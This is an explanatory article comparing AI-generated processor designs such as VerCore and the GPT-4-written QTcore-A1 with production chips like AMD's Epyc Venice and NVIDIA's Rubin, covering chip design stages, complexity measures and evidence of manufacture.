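# The complexity gap between AI-generated chips and production processors

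## How chips are designed and how their complexity is counted

A processor is a chip that carries out the instructions of a program. Teams of engineers design nearly all processors, but since 2023 artificial intelligence systems have also produced complete designs, and factories have turned a few of these into working chips. The AI-made designs are far smaller than the processors on sale. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) presented VerCore, a processor core that an AI system designed at their startup, Verkor. Its layout fits in a square 70 micrometres wide, roughly the thickness of a human hair. NVIDIA's Rubin, an accelerator (a processor specialised for AI calculations), has 336 billion transistors, the electrical switches that make up a digital circuit. According to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*, they sit on two pieces of silicon, or dies,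 of around 800 square millimetres each. Together, the two dies have enough area for more than 300,000 copies of VerCore.

That arithmetic is correct, but it exaggerates how much more design work went into Rubin, because much of its area holds copies of the same circuits. No single number captures the complexity gap between AI-made and production chips, because they differ in size, manufacturing process, features and readiness for sale.

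### From specification to silicon

Krishna and colleagues estimate that developing a leading-edge chip costs well over $400 million and takes 18 to 36 months, even with hundreds of engineers. Their company sells a way to shorten this work, so they have an interest in high estimates, but nobody disputes that the process is long. Engineers do most of the work with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which simulates, synthesises, lays out and checks chips.

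Chip design begins with a specification of what the chip must do. A processor's specification names its instruction set, the commands the processor can execute (RISC-V is a widely used open instruction set). The specification also sets targets for power, performance and area (PPA), which designers trade against each other.

Architects then choose a microarchitecture, the internal organisation that carries out the processor's instructions. Most cores have a pipeline, so while one instruction executes, the core is already decoding the next and fetching the one after that. An in-order core executes instructions in program order, whereas an out-of-order core starts each one as soon as its inputs are ready. A superscalar core can start more than one instruction per clock cycle, the time step that synchronises the circuit. *µComplexity*, a 2005 study by Bazeghi, Mesa-Martinez and colleagues of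 how much labour processor design takes, describes architects simulating several candidates before they choose one and assign its components to separate teams.

Those teams write register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which describes what the circuit does in each clock cycle. RTL code looks like software, but its lines describe pieces of hardware that all operate at once.

Functional verification checks that the RTL behaves as specified. Engineers run test programs in a simulator, compare the results with those of a trusted reference model, and track coverage, the share of code lines or listed situations that the tests have exercised. No set of tests reaches every state of a processor, so engineers end the stage by convention. According to Bazeghi and colleagues, it ends when the number of outstanding bugs falls to zero and stays there for an agreed time. Verification takes roughly half of project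 time, according to Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey with 604 participants.

A synthesis tool next translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The gates come from a process design kit (PDK), the cell libraries and rules that designers need for one manufacturing process. Placement gives every gate a position on the die, and routing draws the wires. Engineers know the wire lengths, and therefore when each signal arrives, only after routing. At 1 GHz, a signal has a billionth of a second to travel from one register to the next, and the slowest path limits the clock rate of the whole design. Timing closure means changing the design until every signal arrives in time. This can require changes to the RTL, which then needs to be verified again.

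The final checks, called sign-off, confirm the timing, test the drawn shapes against the factory's rules and compare the layout with the netlist. The result is a GDSII file, which contains the layout the factory needs to make the chip. Sending this file to the factory is called tapeout, and a single tapeout can cost tens of millions of dollars, according to Krishna and colleagues.

When the chips come back, engineers test them for faults that the simulations missed, and they usually find some. In the Siemens survey, only 5% of custom-chip respondents reported success with their first silicon in 2026, down from 14.4% in 2024. Most went through several rounds of manufacture before production. Even an experienced team's finished layout therefore usually needs more work before it becomes a working product.

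### Six measures and how each misleads

Companies advertise a chip's transistor count. *Design Entropy Concept*, a paper from the University of Ulm, observes that this number gave an adequate estimate of a project's size in the early days of microelectronics. But most transistors in a modern microprocessor are in its caches, the fast memories next to the cores, and a cache consists largely of one small memory cell repeated millions of times.

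Gate equivalents measure a circuit's size in a way that removes the effect of the manufacturing process. An engineer divides the area of the circuit by the area of the smallest two-input NAND gate in the same cell library. This gate, which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1, has four transistors, so a circuit of 100,000 gate equivalents has roughly 400,000 transistors. But the unit measures area, so the same RTL comes out at more gate equivalents if a designer asks for a higher clock rate, because the synthesis tool then picks larger, stronger gates. Published figures also differ in whether they include memories.

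Die area is a better indicator of a chip's manufacturing cost than of its design effort. It also depends heavily on the fabrication process, so a simple circuit made on an old process can cover more silicon than an elaborate circuit made on a new one.

The process node is the generation of manufacturing technology, such as 130 nm or 3 nm. The name once referred to a length on the chip. Intel's 22 nm node, introduced in 2011, had transistors with gates 26 nm long and fins 8 nm wide, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Better Way to Measure Progress in Semiconductors*. The Intel veteran Paolo Gargini told the magazine that the number had by then "absolutely no meaning". Marketing has made the names even less precise. In *Nanometer Nonsense*, Gwennap complained that both leading foundries, the companies that manufacture chips for others, had let customers describe a 5 nm technology as 4 nm. A smaller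 number from the same foundry still generally means denser circuits, so node names remain useful for ranking.

Several AI-made designs, including VerCore, use ASAP7, a predictive PDK that Arizona State University developed with ARM Research. A predictive PDK models a manufacturing process that no factory runs, in this case one of the 7 nm class. A "7 nm" label on such a design therefore refers to a modeled process and should not be listed in the same column as the node of a chip on sale.

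Lists of microarchitectural features come closer to describing what designers do. They record whether a core is superscalar or out-of-order, whether it predicts branches, and what caches and memory management it has. But the same label can cover very different amounts of work. IVM, one of the designs that Bazeghi and colleagues examined, is an out-of-order core with an elaborate branch predictor, written by four students at the University of Illinois in about a year. It executes only a subset of its instruction set and has no cache hierarchy. Leon3 is an in-order core that starts one instruction at a time, but it implements its whole instruction set and has caches and a memory management unit. The reported effort was 42 person-months for Leon3 and 38 for IVM. The teams differed in productivity, so the totals are only roughly comparable, but they are a reason not to assume that an out-of-order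 core is close to commercial. A list of headline features tends to omit the work needed to make a core complete.

Benchmarks measure a processor's performance, regardless of how it was designed. The usual benchmark for small cores is CoreMark, a program that fits in cache. Its owner, EEMBC, recommends it for testing the pipeline without the effects of memory and input/output. For testing the whole processor, including larger memory systems and several cores, EEMBC offers a separate suite, CoreMark-PRO. Two processors with equal CoreMark scores may therefore perform very differently on a large database or an operating system with many programs open.

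### Total logic and distinct logic

A chip's raw counts can be far out of proportion to the work of designing it. Suppose a team designs a core of 250,000 gate equivalents, gives it one mebibyte of cache, and places 64 identical copies on a die. A standard cache cell uses six transistors to store one bit.

| Part of the chip | Transistors |
|---|---|
| Logic of one core (250,000 × 4) | 1 million |
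| Cache of one core (8.39 million bits × 6) | 50.3 million |
| One core with its cache | 51.3 million |
| 64 cores with their caches | 3.29 billion |

The company could truthfully advertise 3.29 billion transistors. Total logic, which leaves out the memory arrays but includes every copy of every block, is 64 million transistors. Distinct logic, which counts each separately designed block once, is 1 million, plus whatever circuits connect the cores. The advertised count is more than 3,000 times the amount of logic that somebody had to write.

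Bazeghi and colleagues proposed this way of counting and supported it with data. They asked the designers of three processor cores, and of two versions of one further component, how many person-months each part had taken, then tested which measures matched the reported effort across 18 components. The number of statements in the code was a good guide, with the true effort falling between 0.44 and 2.28 times the estimate at 90% confidence. For the number of flip-flops, the circuits that store single bits in the logic, the range was 0.03 to almost 34 times. The number of standard cells was nearly as poor a guide. One component of PUMA, an out-of-order core from the University of Michigan, had 9,709 cells and took four person-months, while the Leon3 pipeline had 3,586 cells and took 24. When the researchers counted repeated components every time they appeared instead of once, two measures based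 on synthesis results that had worked acceptably also became unreliable.

These were small designs, most of them academic, and the study stops before timing closure. It also has caveats that matter more for a large chip. Reusing a block takes some integration work even if the block is unchanged, and enlarging a structure can make timing closure harder. Bazeghi and colleagues defended counting each component once partly by arguing that a design rarely contains ten copies of anything at the level they were considering. Rubin contains 224 copies of one multiprocessor. Even if these multiprocessors accounted for every transistor on the two dies, each would have at most 1.5 billion, and each contains four copies of NVIDIA's unit for matrix arithmetic. But designers must also supply all 224 with data and coordinate their work, a problem that a single multiprocessor does not pose. A fair comparison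 therefore needs both total logic, which overstates the work behind such a chip, and distinct logic, which understates it.

### Four stages of proof

Announcements of AI-made chips often don't distinguish between different kinds of evidence. In *Architecture 2.0*, a book in progress on AI in computer architecture, Janapa Reddi (2026) asks how one can "tell a real result from a confident demonstration". For processors, the answer depends largely on whether a design has been simulated, laid out, run on reprogrammable hardware, or manufactured and tested.

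A simulator computes, cycle by cycle, what the RTL would do. This tests the design's logic, but only for the programs that someone ran on it. RTL simulation normally doesn't test timing, because it assumes that every signal arrives in time.

A layout adds estimates of area and clock rate, which are only as accurate as the PDK used to produce them. In *From Natural Language to a 1.55 GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, Hsu used an agent, a language model that runs tools in a loop, reads their results and decides its next step. On a single workstation, it took a small RISC-V core to layout at 100 MHz for SkyWater's 130 nm process, which is used to manufacture chips. The 1.55 GHz in the title is for a version in ASAP7, which no factory runs. In *ChipOmni*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026) report that an agent turned a plain-language RISC-V specification into the layout of a micro-SoC, a very small system-on-chip,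 with no human help after the start. That layout passed physical sign-off, which checks its shapes against design rules, but only a manufactured chip can show that the circuit works.

An FPGA is a chip that users can reprogram to behave like another circuit. A design on an FPGA runs fast enough to start an operating system, which can expose bugs that would take weeks to reach in simulation. Its speed and power consumption on the FPGA are poor predictors of what they would be on a dedicated chip. Engineers can put RTL on an FPGA before they have any layout, so a design that has run on an FPGA doesn't necessarily have a layout, or vice versa.

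Manufacturing and testing a chip show whether it works. In 2023 a group led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences reached this stage with an AI-designed processor, which it tested in a small computer able to run Linux, Halfacree reported in *Researchers Build an AI for Chip Design*. When TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* covered VerCore in spring 2026, Verkor had simulated the processor, laid it out and planned an FPGA version, but had not yet manufactured it. Krishna and colleagues describe their system as producing layouts ready for tapeout, but no factory could make VerCore's current layout because ASAP7 doesn't correspond to any real production line. A chip that works on a test board may still be far from sale, which requires reliable manufacture in volume and software that customers can use.

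### What "AI-designed" can mean

The phrase "AI-generated chip" covers anything from AI suggesting a few lines of code to AI producing the whole design from a specification. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, 2025) sorts this range into levels modelled on those for self-driving cars. At L2, engineers run the design flow and AI predicts outcomes or proposes settings. At L3, an agent writes code and operates the tools while people monitor it. At L4, people state only what they want, and the system produces a finished layout.

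Commercial use of AI in chip design began with narrow tasks. Google has used AlphaChip to position large blocks on its production AI chips, but AlphaChip does not write their logic. NVIDIA uses AI in circuit design, layout and verification, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* (2026). In the same piece, the company's Bill Dally called designing a whole graphics processor from a prompt a distant goal. In December 2025, Zang and colleagues knew of no language-model agent that had taken an industrial chip to tapeout without human help.

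Even in ambitious projects, how much the AI designs depends on how many decisions people have already made in the specification. VerCore's requirements were only 219 words long, but the people who wrote them had chosen a simple core with a five-stage, in-order pipeline that starts one instruction at a time. The agent worked out how to build that microarchitecture and make it fast.

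## What a production processor contains in 2026

AMD launched its Epyc 9006 series of server processors, code-named Venice, in July 2026. According to AMD's launch slides (AMD, 2026), the series uses 2 nm and 6 nm manufacturing processes and was already in production, with servers and cloud machines due from the fourth quarter. The largest model, the Epyc 9996, has 256 cores and costs $14,904 per chip in quantities of a thousand.

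AMD's Epyc 9996 has ten dies in one package. Eight are identical compute dies, each with 32 cores and 128 MB of level-3 cache, the large cache that the cores on a die share, according to xpu.pub's *AMD Scales Epyc 9006 “Venice” to 256 Cores*. The other two connect the cores to memory and other devices. Tom's Hardware's *AMD’s 256-core Epyc 9996 ‘Venice’ claims up to a 3.4x jump* lists a base clock of 2.55 GHz, a peak of 4.1 GHz and a power rating of 600 watts. Sixteen memory channels supply up to 1.6 terabytes per second.

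Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD EPYC Venice CPUs Stomp NVIDIA's Vera*, puts AMD's EPYC Venice at 203 billion transistors. At six transistors per bit, its gigabyte of level-3 cache takes up about 52 billion of these, and the cores' private level-2 caches, 1 MB each, take up another 13 billion. That leaves about 138 billion for everything else, so each of the 256 cores, all copies of a single design, has at most 540 million transistors outside those two levels of cache.

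Designing a core means balancing work per clock cycle, clock rate, power and area, which Rißka's *AMD Zen 6* describes as constantly in conflict. AMD therefore builds two versions of its current core, the full-sized Zen 6 and the more compact Zen 6c. The 256-core model uses Zen 6c, while a 96-core model uses Zen 6 and reaches 5 GHz.

### How a wide out-of-order core works

A simple five-stage pipeline fetches an instruction, decodes it, executes it, accesses memory if necessary and writes back the result. Instructions move through these stages in order, so if an instruction needs data not in the cache, the ones behind it stop too. Reading from main memory takes on the order of 100 nanoseconds, or about 340 clock cycles at 3.4 GHz, and the core does no useful work for most of that time.

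Wide out-of-order cores have a lot of extra circuitry to fill such gaps. Arbel, a server processor that the startup NextSilicon is developing, is a useful example because it uses RISC-V, the instruction set of many AI-made cores. NextSilicon's *Server-Class RISC-V. No Compromises* lists 64 cores on a 5 nm process at 3.4 GHz. Each core is 10 instructions wide and has a 480-entry reorder buffer, which tracks unfinished instructions.

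A branch is an instruction that may send the program to a different place, depending on a condition. Roughly one in five instructions in ordinary code is a branch, so a core that takes in ten instructions per cycle meets about two branches per cycle, well before it can evaluate their conditions. A **branch predictor** uses tables of past outcomes to choose a direction and a target address, and the core continues along the predicted path. *Rzut okiem na najnowszą mikroarchitekturę AMD Zen 6/6C* (Wedelek, 2026) reports that Zen 6 can predict two taken branches per cycle and remembers up to 64 return addresses. A five-stage pipeline can manage without branch prediction because it usually determines the right direction after fetching only one or two wrong instructions.

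**Register renaming** removes conflicts that exist only because programs have few register names. RISC-V has 32 integer registers, so compilers reuse names for unrelated values. In the example below, the third instruction is unrelated to the first two, but it writes to the same register, x5. The core gives each new result its own physical register, numbered here from p40.

| Instruction in the program | After renaming |
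|---|---|
| Load a value from memory into x5 | Load a value from memory into p40 |
| x6 = x5 + 1 | p41 = p40 + 1 |
| x5 = x7 + x8 | p42 = p12 + p13 |
| x9 = x5 × 2 | p43 = p42 × 2 |

If the load has to wait for main memory, the second instruction waits too. The last two can run without waiting because they no longer share a register with the load. According to Wedelek, Zen 6 has 352 physical registers for this purpose.

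Renaming becomes disproportionately harder as a core gets wider. When ten instructions arrive together, the core must check whether each one needs the result of an earlier one in the group. The tenth has nine predecessors, the ninth has eight, and so on, which makes 45 pairs. With two inputs per instruction, that is 90 comparisons per cycle. A two-wide core needs two comparisons, and a core that handles one instruction at a time needs none.

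Renamed instructions wait in **schedulers**, which send each one to an execution unit as soon as its inputs are ready. Arbel can start 16 scalar instructions (those that work on single values) at once. According to xpu.pub's *NextSilicon Arbel Targets RISC-V Servers*, eight of the 16 units do integer arithmetic and three handle branches, which leaves five for loads and stores. Three more units work on 256-bit vectors, each of which can hold eight 32-bit numbers.

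The **reorder buffer** hides out-of-order execution from the program. It lists instructions in their original order, and the core makes their results permanent in that order, oldest first. If the 200th instruction tries to read a forbidden address, the processor must hand control to the operating system with the first 199 instructions finished and no effects from any later ones, even though the core may already have executed dozens of them.

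Arbel's 480-entry buffer fills in 48 cycles if ten instructions arrive per cycle and the oldest one is stuck. That covers many waits for a nearby cache but is far short of the 340 cycles for main memory. Zen 6 has a 640-entry buffer and takes in eight instructions per cycle, so its buffer fills in 80 cycles. Both designs therefore also depend on large caches and on circuits that fetch data before the program needs it.

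A large buffer also requires a very accurate branch predictor. If one instruction in five is a branch, 480 instructions contain about 96 branches. If the core has not yet resolved any of them and each prediction is right 99% of the time, the chance that all 96 are right is 38%. At 99.9% accuracy, it is 91%. The last fraction of a percent in accuracy therefore matters a great deal in a core like Arbel, but hardly at all in a five-stage pipeline.

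A **speculative load** runs before the core has finished computing the address of an earlier store, on the prediction that the two addresses differ. This saves time if the prediction is right, but if the addresses match, the load needs the value that the store is about to write. Fast cores usually run the load early, record it, and compare the addresses once both are available. Zen 6 can track 80 loads and 128 stores in this way, and can perform up to four loads and two stores per cycle.

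**Recovery** begins when the core finds that a prediction was wrong. The core discards every instruction after the mistake, restores the earlier assignment of register names, frees the physical registers those instructions held, removes their loads and stores from the queues and starts fetching from the right address. Older instructions continue in the meantime. A bug in any of these steps may show up only when several rare events coincide, such as a forbidden memory access just behind a mispredicted branch. Even a correct core leaves some traces, because discarded loads have already changed the cache. The Spectre attacks, disclosed in 2018, use those traces to read secret data.

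Each Zen 6 core also runs two threads, or independent streams of instructions. The threads compete for the same eight slots in every cycle, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD pubs first Zen 6 document for developers*.

Very little of the resulting silicon does arithmetic. The Next Platform's *NextSilicon Takes Aim At CPUs And GPUs With “Maverick-2” Dataflow Engine* reports that Ilan Tayari, a co-founder of NextSilicon, put the share at about 2% of a typical CPU. Tayari was promoting an accelerator that omits most of this machinery, and the figure doesn't measure how much the machinery speeds up ordinary programs. But it helps explain why two cores that execute the same instruction set can differ so much in size.

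Even a complete core of this kind is only part of a product. A white paper by AMD (2026) lists what else customers expect from a server processor, including tested firmware, operating system and compiler support, memory and device compatibility, error containment, and qualification by server manufacturers. AMD counts more than 450 server models and 1,600 types of cloud machine that use Epyc processors, and each new generation benefits from faults that customers found in earlier ones. The white paper is marketing, but a new entrant does lack this experience.

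### Accelerators repeat simpler blocks

AI accelerators have more transistors than server CPUs, but they are complex in a different way. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduces eight AI computing platforms to one general pattern. Compute cores and their private memory form a block, many blocks share further memory on the chip, and larger memory sits on separate chips.

NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 has two dies with 104 billion transistors each on a 4 nm process, according to The Next Platform. Both dies are close to the largest size a lithography machine can print in one exposure, around 800 square millimetres. Blackwell's 2026 successor, Rubin, also has two dies of about that size but fits 336 billion transistors on them, 60% more than Blackwell, partly because it uses a 3 nm process.

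Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read and write its memory, has grown even faster. Blackwell has up to 192 GB of high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips next to the processor), which supplies 8 terabytes per second. In its slides, AMD advertises 432 GB and 23.3 terabytes per second for its own new accelerators and describes these as 50% and 6% more than Rubin offers, which implies 288 GB and about 22 terabytes per second for Rubin. AMD has no reason to overstate a competitor's specifications, so Rubin's true figures are unlikely to be lower.

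These chips work without most of the machinery in Arbel or Zen 6. When one group of threads has to wait for memory, a multiprocessor switches to another group, so it has less need to find independent instructions within a single program. The chips also run at lower clock rates. The Next Platform gives 1.5 GHz as normal for a graphics processor, compared with the Epyc 9996's peak of 4.1 GHz.

An AI-made accelerator could therefore resemble one block of a commercial chip more closely than an AI-made CPU core resembles Zen 6, but hundreds of blocks would still need to be connected.

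### The small end of the market

Most processors on sale are far simpler than Rubin or Epyc. Manufacturers ship billions of microcontrollers every year, small chips that control washing machines, sensors, toys and car windows. Arm's Cortex-M0, a popular 32-bit core for such chips, has a three-stage pipeline and about 12,000 gates in its smallest configuration. More capable cores in the same family have tens of thousands of gates. The RP2040, a microcontroller that Raspberry Pi sells for about a dollar, has two cores of a closely related design, the Cortex-M0+.

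| | Epyc 9996 | Arbel (planned) | RP2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 2 nm and 6 nm | 5 nm | 40 nm |
| Cores | 256 | 64 | 2 |
| Order of execution | Out of order | Out of order | In order |
| Instructions taken in per cycle, per core | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| Highest clock rate | 4.1 GHz | 3.4 GHz | 133 MHz |
| Level-2 cache per core | 1 MB | 2 MB | None |
| Level-3 cache | 1,024 MB | 128 MB | None |

The complexity gap depends heavily on which production chip is used for comparison. An AI-made core of 50,000 gate equivalents has about 200,000 transistors. The whole Epyc 9996 has a million times as many. A single Zen 6c core, which is a fairer comparison, has up to 2,700 times as many, excluding its larger caches. But the AI-made core is about four times the size of the smallest Cortex-M0, and VerCore's five-stage pipeline is longer than the Cortex-M0's three-stage pipeline.

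AI systems can already design cores with the size and microarchitecture of commercially useful ones. At this end of the market, the gap is mostly in readiness for sale. With a core from Arm, a customer also gets compilers, debugging tools, years of testing and the knowledge that the same core already works in billions of devices.

Small cores are also useful inside big chips. NextSilicon's Maverick-2 accelerator contains 32 RISC-V cores for code that does not suit its main computing blocks. An AI-made core could in principle reach the market in a supporting role like this long before anyone sells an AI-made server processor.

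### Cost, staff and schedule

Krishna and colleagues estimate that a leading-edge chip requires $400 million and 18 to 36 months. NextSilicon, a company outside the design-automation business, provides a rough check on that estimate. The Next Platform reports that the company needed eight years and $303 million in funding to bring Maverick-2, a 5 nm chip with 54 billion transistors, to market.

Besides Maverick-2, that sum paid for an earlier proof-of-concept accelerator, a compiler that adapts existing programs to NextSilicon's unusual hardware, and a test chip for Arbel. However, 5 nm was no longer the leading edge when Maverick-2 arrived, and newer processes cost more to design for. The case supports a cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars but cannot confirm the $400 million figure for a chip at 2 or 3 nm.

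Staffing figures are harder to find than funding figures. If NextSilicon had spent all its funding on engineers at an assumed $250,000 a year each, it could have employed an average of about 150 over the eight years, or 1,200 person-years. The true number was probably lower, because the company also had to pay for manufacturing, software licences and offices. Still, 1,200 person-years is more than 300 times the 42 person-months that Bazeghi and colleagues recorded for Leon3, a small but complete core. The "hundreds of engineers" that Krishna and colleagues describe are therefore plausible for an established company working to a shorter deadline.

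AMD's accounts are less helpful because the $4.2 billion in operating expenses it reported for the second quarter of 2026 covers all its products, as well as sales and administration (AMD, 2026).

AMD releases a new generation of server processors every two years. According to xpu.pub, it had already begun work on Zen 8, due in 2030, when it launched Venice. A new core therefore takes AMD about four years or more, and the company develops several generations at once to keep to its two-year schedule. The 18 to 36 months that Krishna and colleagues give probably fits a chip that reuses existing cores better than one with a new core. Each generation also builds on the last. AMD says Zen 6c does 27% more work per clock cycle than Zen 5, although Rißka points out that this is an unusual comparison and that companies tend to choose such comparisons when they produce a larger number.

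Working silicon can arrive years before the product. NextSilicon presented its Arbel test chip in 2025, and customers have been evaluating it since, but xpu.pub expects the 64-core processor to ship only in early 2028. The core design has changed from six integer units and four 128-bit vector units in the test chip to eight integer units and three 256-bit vector units in the current specification.

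## QTcore-A1, an 8-bit processor written with GPT-4 in 2023

OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023. Less than six weeks later, researchers submitted QTcore-A1, a processor whose hardware code GPT-4 had written, for manufacture. Blocklove, Garg and colleagues (2023) describe the project in *Chip-Chat* and say they believe it was the first tapeout with hardware code written entirely by AI. The processor is tiny even compared with microcontrollers.

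The researchers had QTcore-A1 made through Tiny Tapeout, which limited its size. The service puts many small designs on one shared chip so that students and hobbyists can afford manufacture. Its third chip carried 249 projects and used SkyWater's 130 nm process. Each participant got eight input pins, eight output pins and room for nominally 1,000 standard cells, the ready-made gates and flip-flops in a process design kit (PDK). Hammond Pearce, the engineer who worked with GPT-4, stated the cell limit in his first message and proposed an 8-bit accumulator machine with one-byte instructions. GPT-4 contributed to nearly every later step but did not choose the kind of processor.

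### One register and 17 bytes of memory

An accumulator machine has a single working register, the accumulator. Nearly every instruction reads or changes it, so an instruction needs to specify at most one other value. A RISC-V addition specifies three of 32 registers, which takes 15 bits, not counting the operation code. A QTcore-A1 instruction is only eight bits long. Seven of the processor's 24 instructions combine a 3-bit operation code with a 5-bit memory address, and the other 17 share the remaining codes.

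The program below adds 5 and 3. Program and data share one memory, so the four instructions occupy bytes 0 to 3, the two numbers are in bytes 4 and 5, and the result goes into byte 6.

| Byte | Instruction | Stored as | Accumulator afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | LDA 4 (load byte 4) | 000 00100 | 5 |
| 1 | ADD 5 (add byte 5) | 010 00101 | 8 |
| 2 | STA 6 (store in byte 6) | 001 00110 | 8 |
| 3 | HLT (stop) | 11111111 | 8 |

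Each instruction takes two clock cycles. In the first, the processor fetches the byte whose address is in its program counter and adds one to the counter. In the second, it executes the instruction. For the byte at address 1, the first three bits select addition and the last five select the byte at address 5, which holds 3, so the processor adds 3 to the 5 already in the accumulator. The sum overwrites the 5, so a longer program that needed an intermediate result again would have to use one instruction to store it and another to load it back.

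This program fills seven of QTcore-A1's 17 bytes. One of the 17 is reserved for input and output, with seven outputs for a numeric display and one input for a button. A separate table of ten fixed bytes holds patterns for the display. Pearce had aimed for 32 bytes, the most that a 5-bit address can reach. Intel's 4004 of 1971, also an accumulator machine, could address 4,096 locations of program memory with the 12-bit addresses that Carlini describes, although that memory was on separate chips.

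The finished layout has 999 logic cells, 168 flip-flops and 126 buffers, which strengthen signals. Another 304 cells serve only electrical purposes. The 17 bytes of memory use 136 of the flip-flops, about four fifths. QTcore-A1 filled 59.95% of its allotted area, more than any other project on the chip. The average project had about 320 cells.

Blocklove and colleagues do not give QTcore-A1's area, but the cell counts allow a rough estimate. If a logic cell averages two to three gate equivalents and a flip-flop takes about five, the processor has about 3,000 to 4,000 gate equivalents. A NAND gate in SkyWater's standard library covers a little under 4 square micrometres, so the cells would cover 0.011 to 0.015 square millimetres. That is more than twice the area of VerCore, a much more complex core laid out for a 7 nm-class process.

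QTcore-A1's estimated top clock rate was 125 kHz, mostly because Tiny Tapeout passed every project's inputs and outputs through one long, slow chain. The design tools estimated 114 MHz for the same processor on an FPGA.

### GPT-4 wrote the code and an engineer did the rest

GPT-4 wrote most of the processor's specification and all of its code in Verilog, a standard language for RTL. Pearce planned the work, ran the tools, wrote the tests and reported errors back to GPT-4. Pearce also wrote a small file that connected the processor to the shared chip, so the claim that AI wrote all the code applies only to the processor itself.

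Pearce used GPT-4 through an ordinary chat window. It could process only a few thousand words at a time, so Pearce split the design into 11 conversations and copied a growing specification from each one into the next. The first conversation defined the instruction set, and later ones covered the registers, the arithmetic unit and the control unit, which determines what the other parts do in each cycle.

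Pearce sent 125 messages to GPT-4, and also discarded an answer and had it try again 65 times. The request for the control unit's inputs and outputs took 11 attempts, and the accepted answer still lacked some signals, which had to be added in later messages. Of the 65 retries, 57 came in the first eight topics. Blocklove and colleagues attribute the decline to Pearce's growing experience with GPT-4, but the early topics also included most of the planning, which may have been harder.

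Some mistakes appeared only when Pearce ran programs on the simulated processor. In the first version of the instruction set, conditional branches skipped two instructions forward. That was too short to step over a jump, because a program must first load the jump's target into the accumulator. Pearce and GPT-4 lengthened the skip to three instructions and revised the control unit to match. A shift register that GPT-4 had written also failed when it was one bit wide. Pearce pasted in the code with a one-line description of the fault, and GPT-4 returned a corrected version. Such repairs took 19 of the 125 messages.

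Testing went much worse than design. GPT-4 repeatedly failed to produce usable testbenches, the code that feeds inputs to a circuit and checks its outputs, and many did not compile. It wrote an assembler, a program that translates instruction names into bytes, but no substantial test program for the processor. Pearce therefore wrote the programs that checked all 24 instructions.

A person took part in every exchange in this project, so it cannot show how often GPT-4 needed human help. The same four researchers measured that in *Evaluating LLMs for Hardware Design and Test* (Blocklove, Garg and colleagues, 2024), using eight much simpler circuits, such as a traffic-light controller and a dice roller. GPT-4 wrote both the circuit and its testbench, three times for each circuit. The researchers pasted error messages back without comment and gave a hint only when the same kind of error had appeared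 three times. Of the 24 conversations, 10 passed without hints, 12 passed after hints, and 2 failed. Most of the repairs were to the tests rather than the circuits.

Passing its test did not guarantee that a circuit was correct either. One dice roller produced a 2 on its first roll and a 1 on every roll after that, whichever die the user selected. It passed because the test, which GPT-4 had also written, did not check for this. Pearce's own test programs are therefore an important part of the evidence that QTcore-A1 was correct.

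The project took at least 22.8 hours of GPT-4 access, mainly because OpenAI limited users to 25 messages every three hours. Blocklove and colleagues calculated that GPT-4 could have generated all the answers in under 100 minutes, not counting the engineer's time. The engineer spent much of that time copying text between the chat window and the design tools, a task agents now do themselves. In 2026 Hsu's agent took a 130 nm RISC-V core from a specification of about 70 lines to layout in 66 minutes, without human intervention and at a usage cost of $3.60. Hsu did not have that core manufactured.

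### Results from the manufactured chip

*Chip-Chat* appeared in May 2023, and Tiny Tapeout did not expect the chips until October. The paper's tests therefore used simulation and an FPGA, where the processor ran Pearce's programs correctly.

The researchers had put one set of their eight simple circuits on the same die as QTcore-A1. In the 2024 paper, Blocklove and colleagues report that all eight behaved on the manufactured chip as they had in simulation. The set included the faulty dice roller and two circuits whose conversations had counted as failures, so the factory reproduced the designs faithfully, including at least one fault. This is indirect evidence that the manufactured QTcore-A1 works, because the processor had passed its tests before manufacture, but the 2024 paper has no results for the processor itself.

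A video in NYU Tandon's *ChatGPT designed a processor, and it has been successfully fabricated* showed the manufactured QTcore-C1, the larger successor to QTcore-A1, controlling a Christmas light show. Pearce won a contest with this design. Efabless (2023), the company that organised the manufacturing run for Tiny Tapeout 3, held the contest and gave participants three weeks to design a chip with generative AI. According to Efabless, QTcore-C1 has 256 bytes of memory, a timer, 8-bit input and output ports, and a way to stop the processor from executing chosen parts of memory. More precisely, it is a co-processor, which assists another, conventionally designed processor on the same chip.

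### What QTcore-A1 lacks as a microcontroller

By the estimate above, QTcore-A1, including its memory, has a quarter to a third as many gates as the smallest Arm Cortex-M0. Microchip's PIC10F200, one of the smallest microcontrollers on sale, is a fairer comparison. It is also an 8-bit design and has just 16 bytes of data memory.

The PIC10F200 keeps its program in separate flash memory, which has room for 256 instructions and retains them when the power is off. It also has its own 4 MHz clock, a timer, and a watchdog circuit that restarts the chip if the program hangs. A small stack stores the return addresses for subroutines, which are pieces of code that several parts of a program share. QTcore-A1 has none of these features. Its subroutine call overwrites the accumulator with the return address, so the program has to save that address elsewhere before using the accumulator for anything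 else.

QTcore-A1 cannot start on its own. Its memory is empty at power-up, so an external device must shift in the program one bit at a time and then supply the clock signal. Collini and Pearce's *RTL Locked QTCore-A1* recommends an ordinary microcontroller for this, which is a more capable processor than QTcore-A1, with a clock of about 1 kHz. At that rate, the four-instruction addition above takes eight milliseconds.

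Blocklove and colleagues describe only one programming tool for QTcore-A1, an assembler that GPT-4 wrote. *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (2026) groups the processor with research designs that were never used in chips in regular service.

### Other small chips from the same period

QTcore-A1 was typical of the designs that language models could help get manufactured in 2023. The eight simple circuits and the logic that selects between them needed 85 logic cells, 44 flip-flops and 39 buffers. Collini and Pearce also submitted a version of QTcore-A1 that, to protect against copying, works properly only with a secret 16-bit key. They had to remove two bytes of memory to make room for the key. At 1,287 cells, this version was the largest project on the chip by cell count. GPT-4 rewrote one module for it and got the structure right at the first attempt, but needed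 several corrections to the constants. Other participants had more than a dozen small processors on the same die. An experienced engineer using GPT-4 had produced a design about the same size as those hobbyists were submitting.

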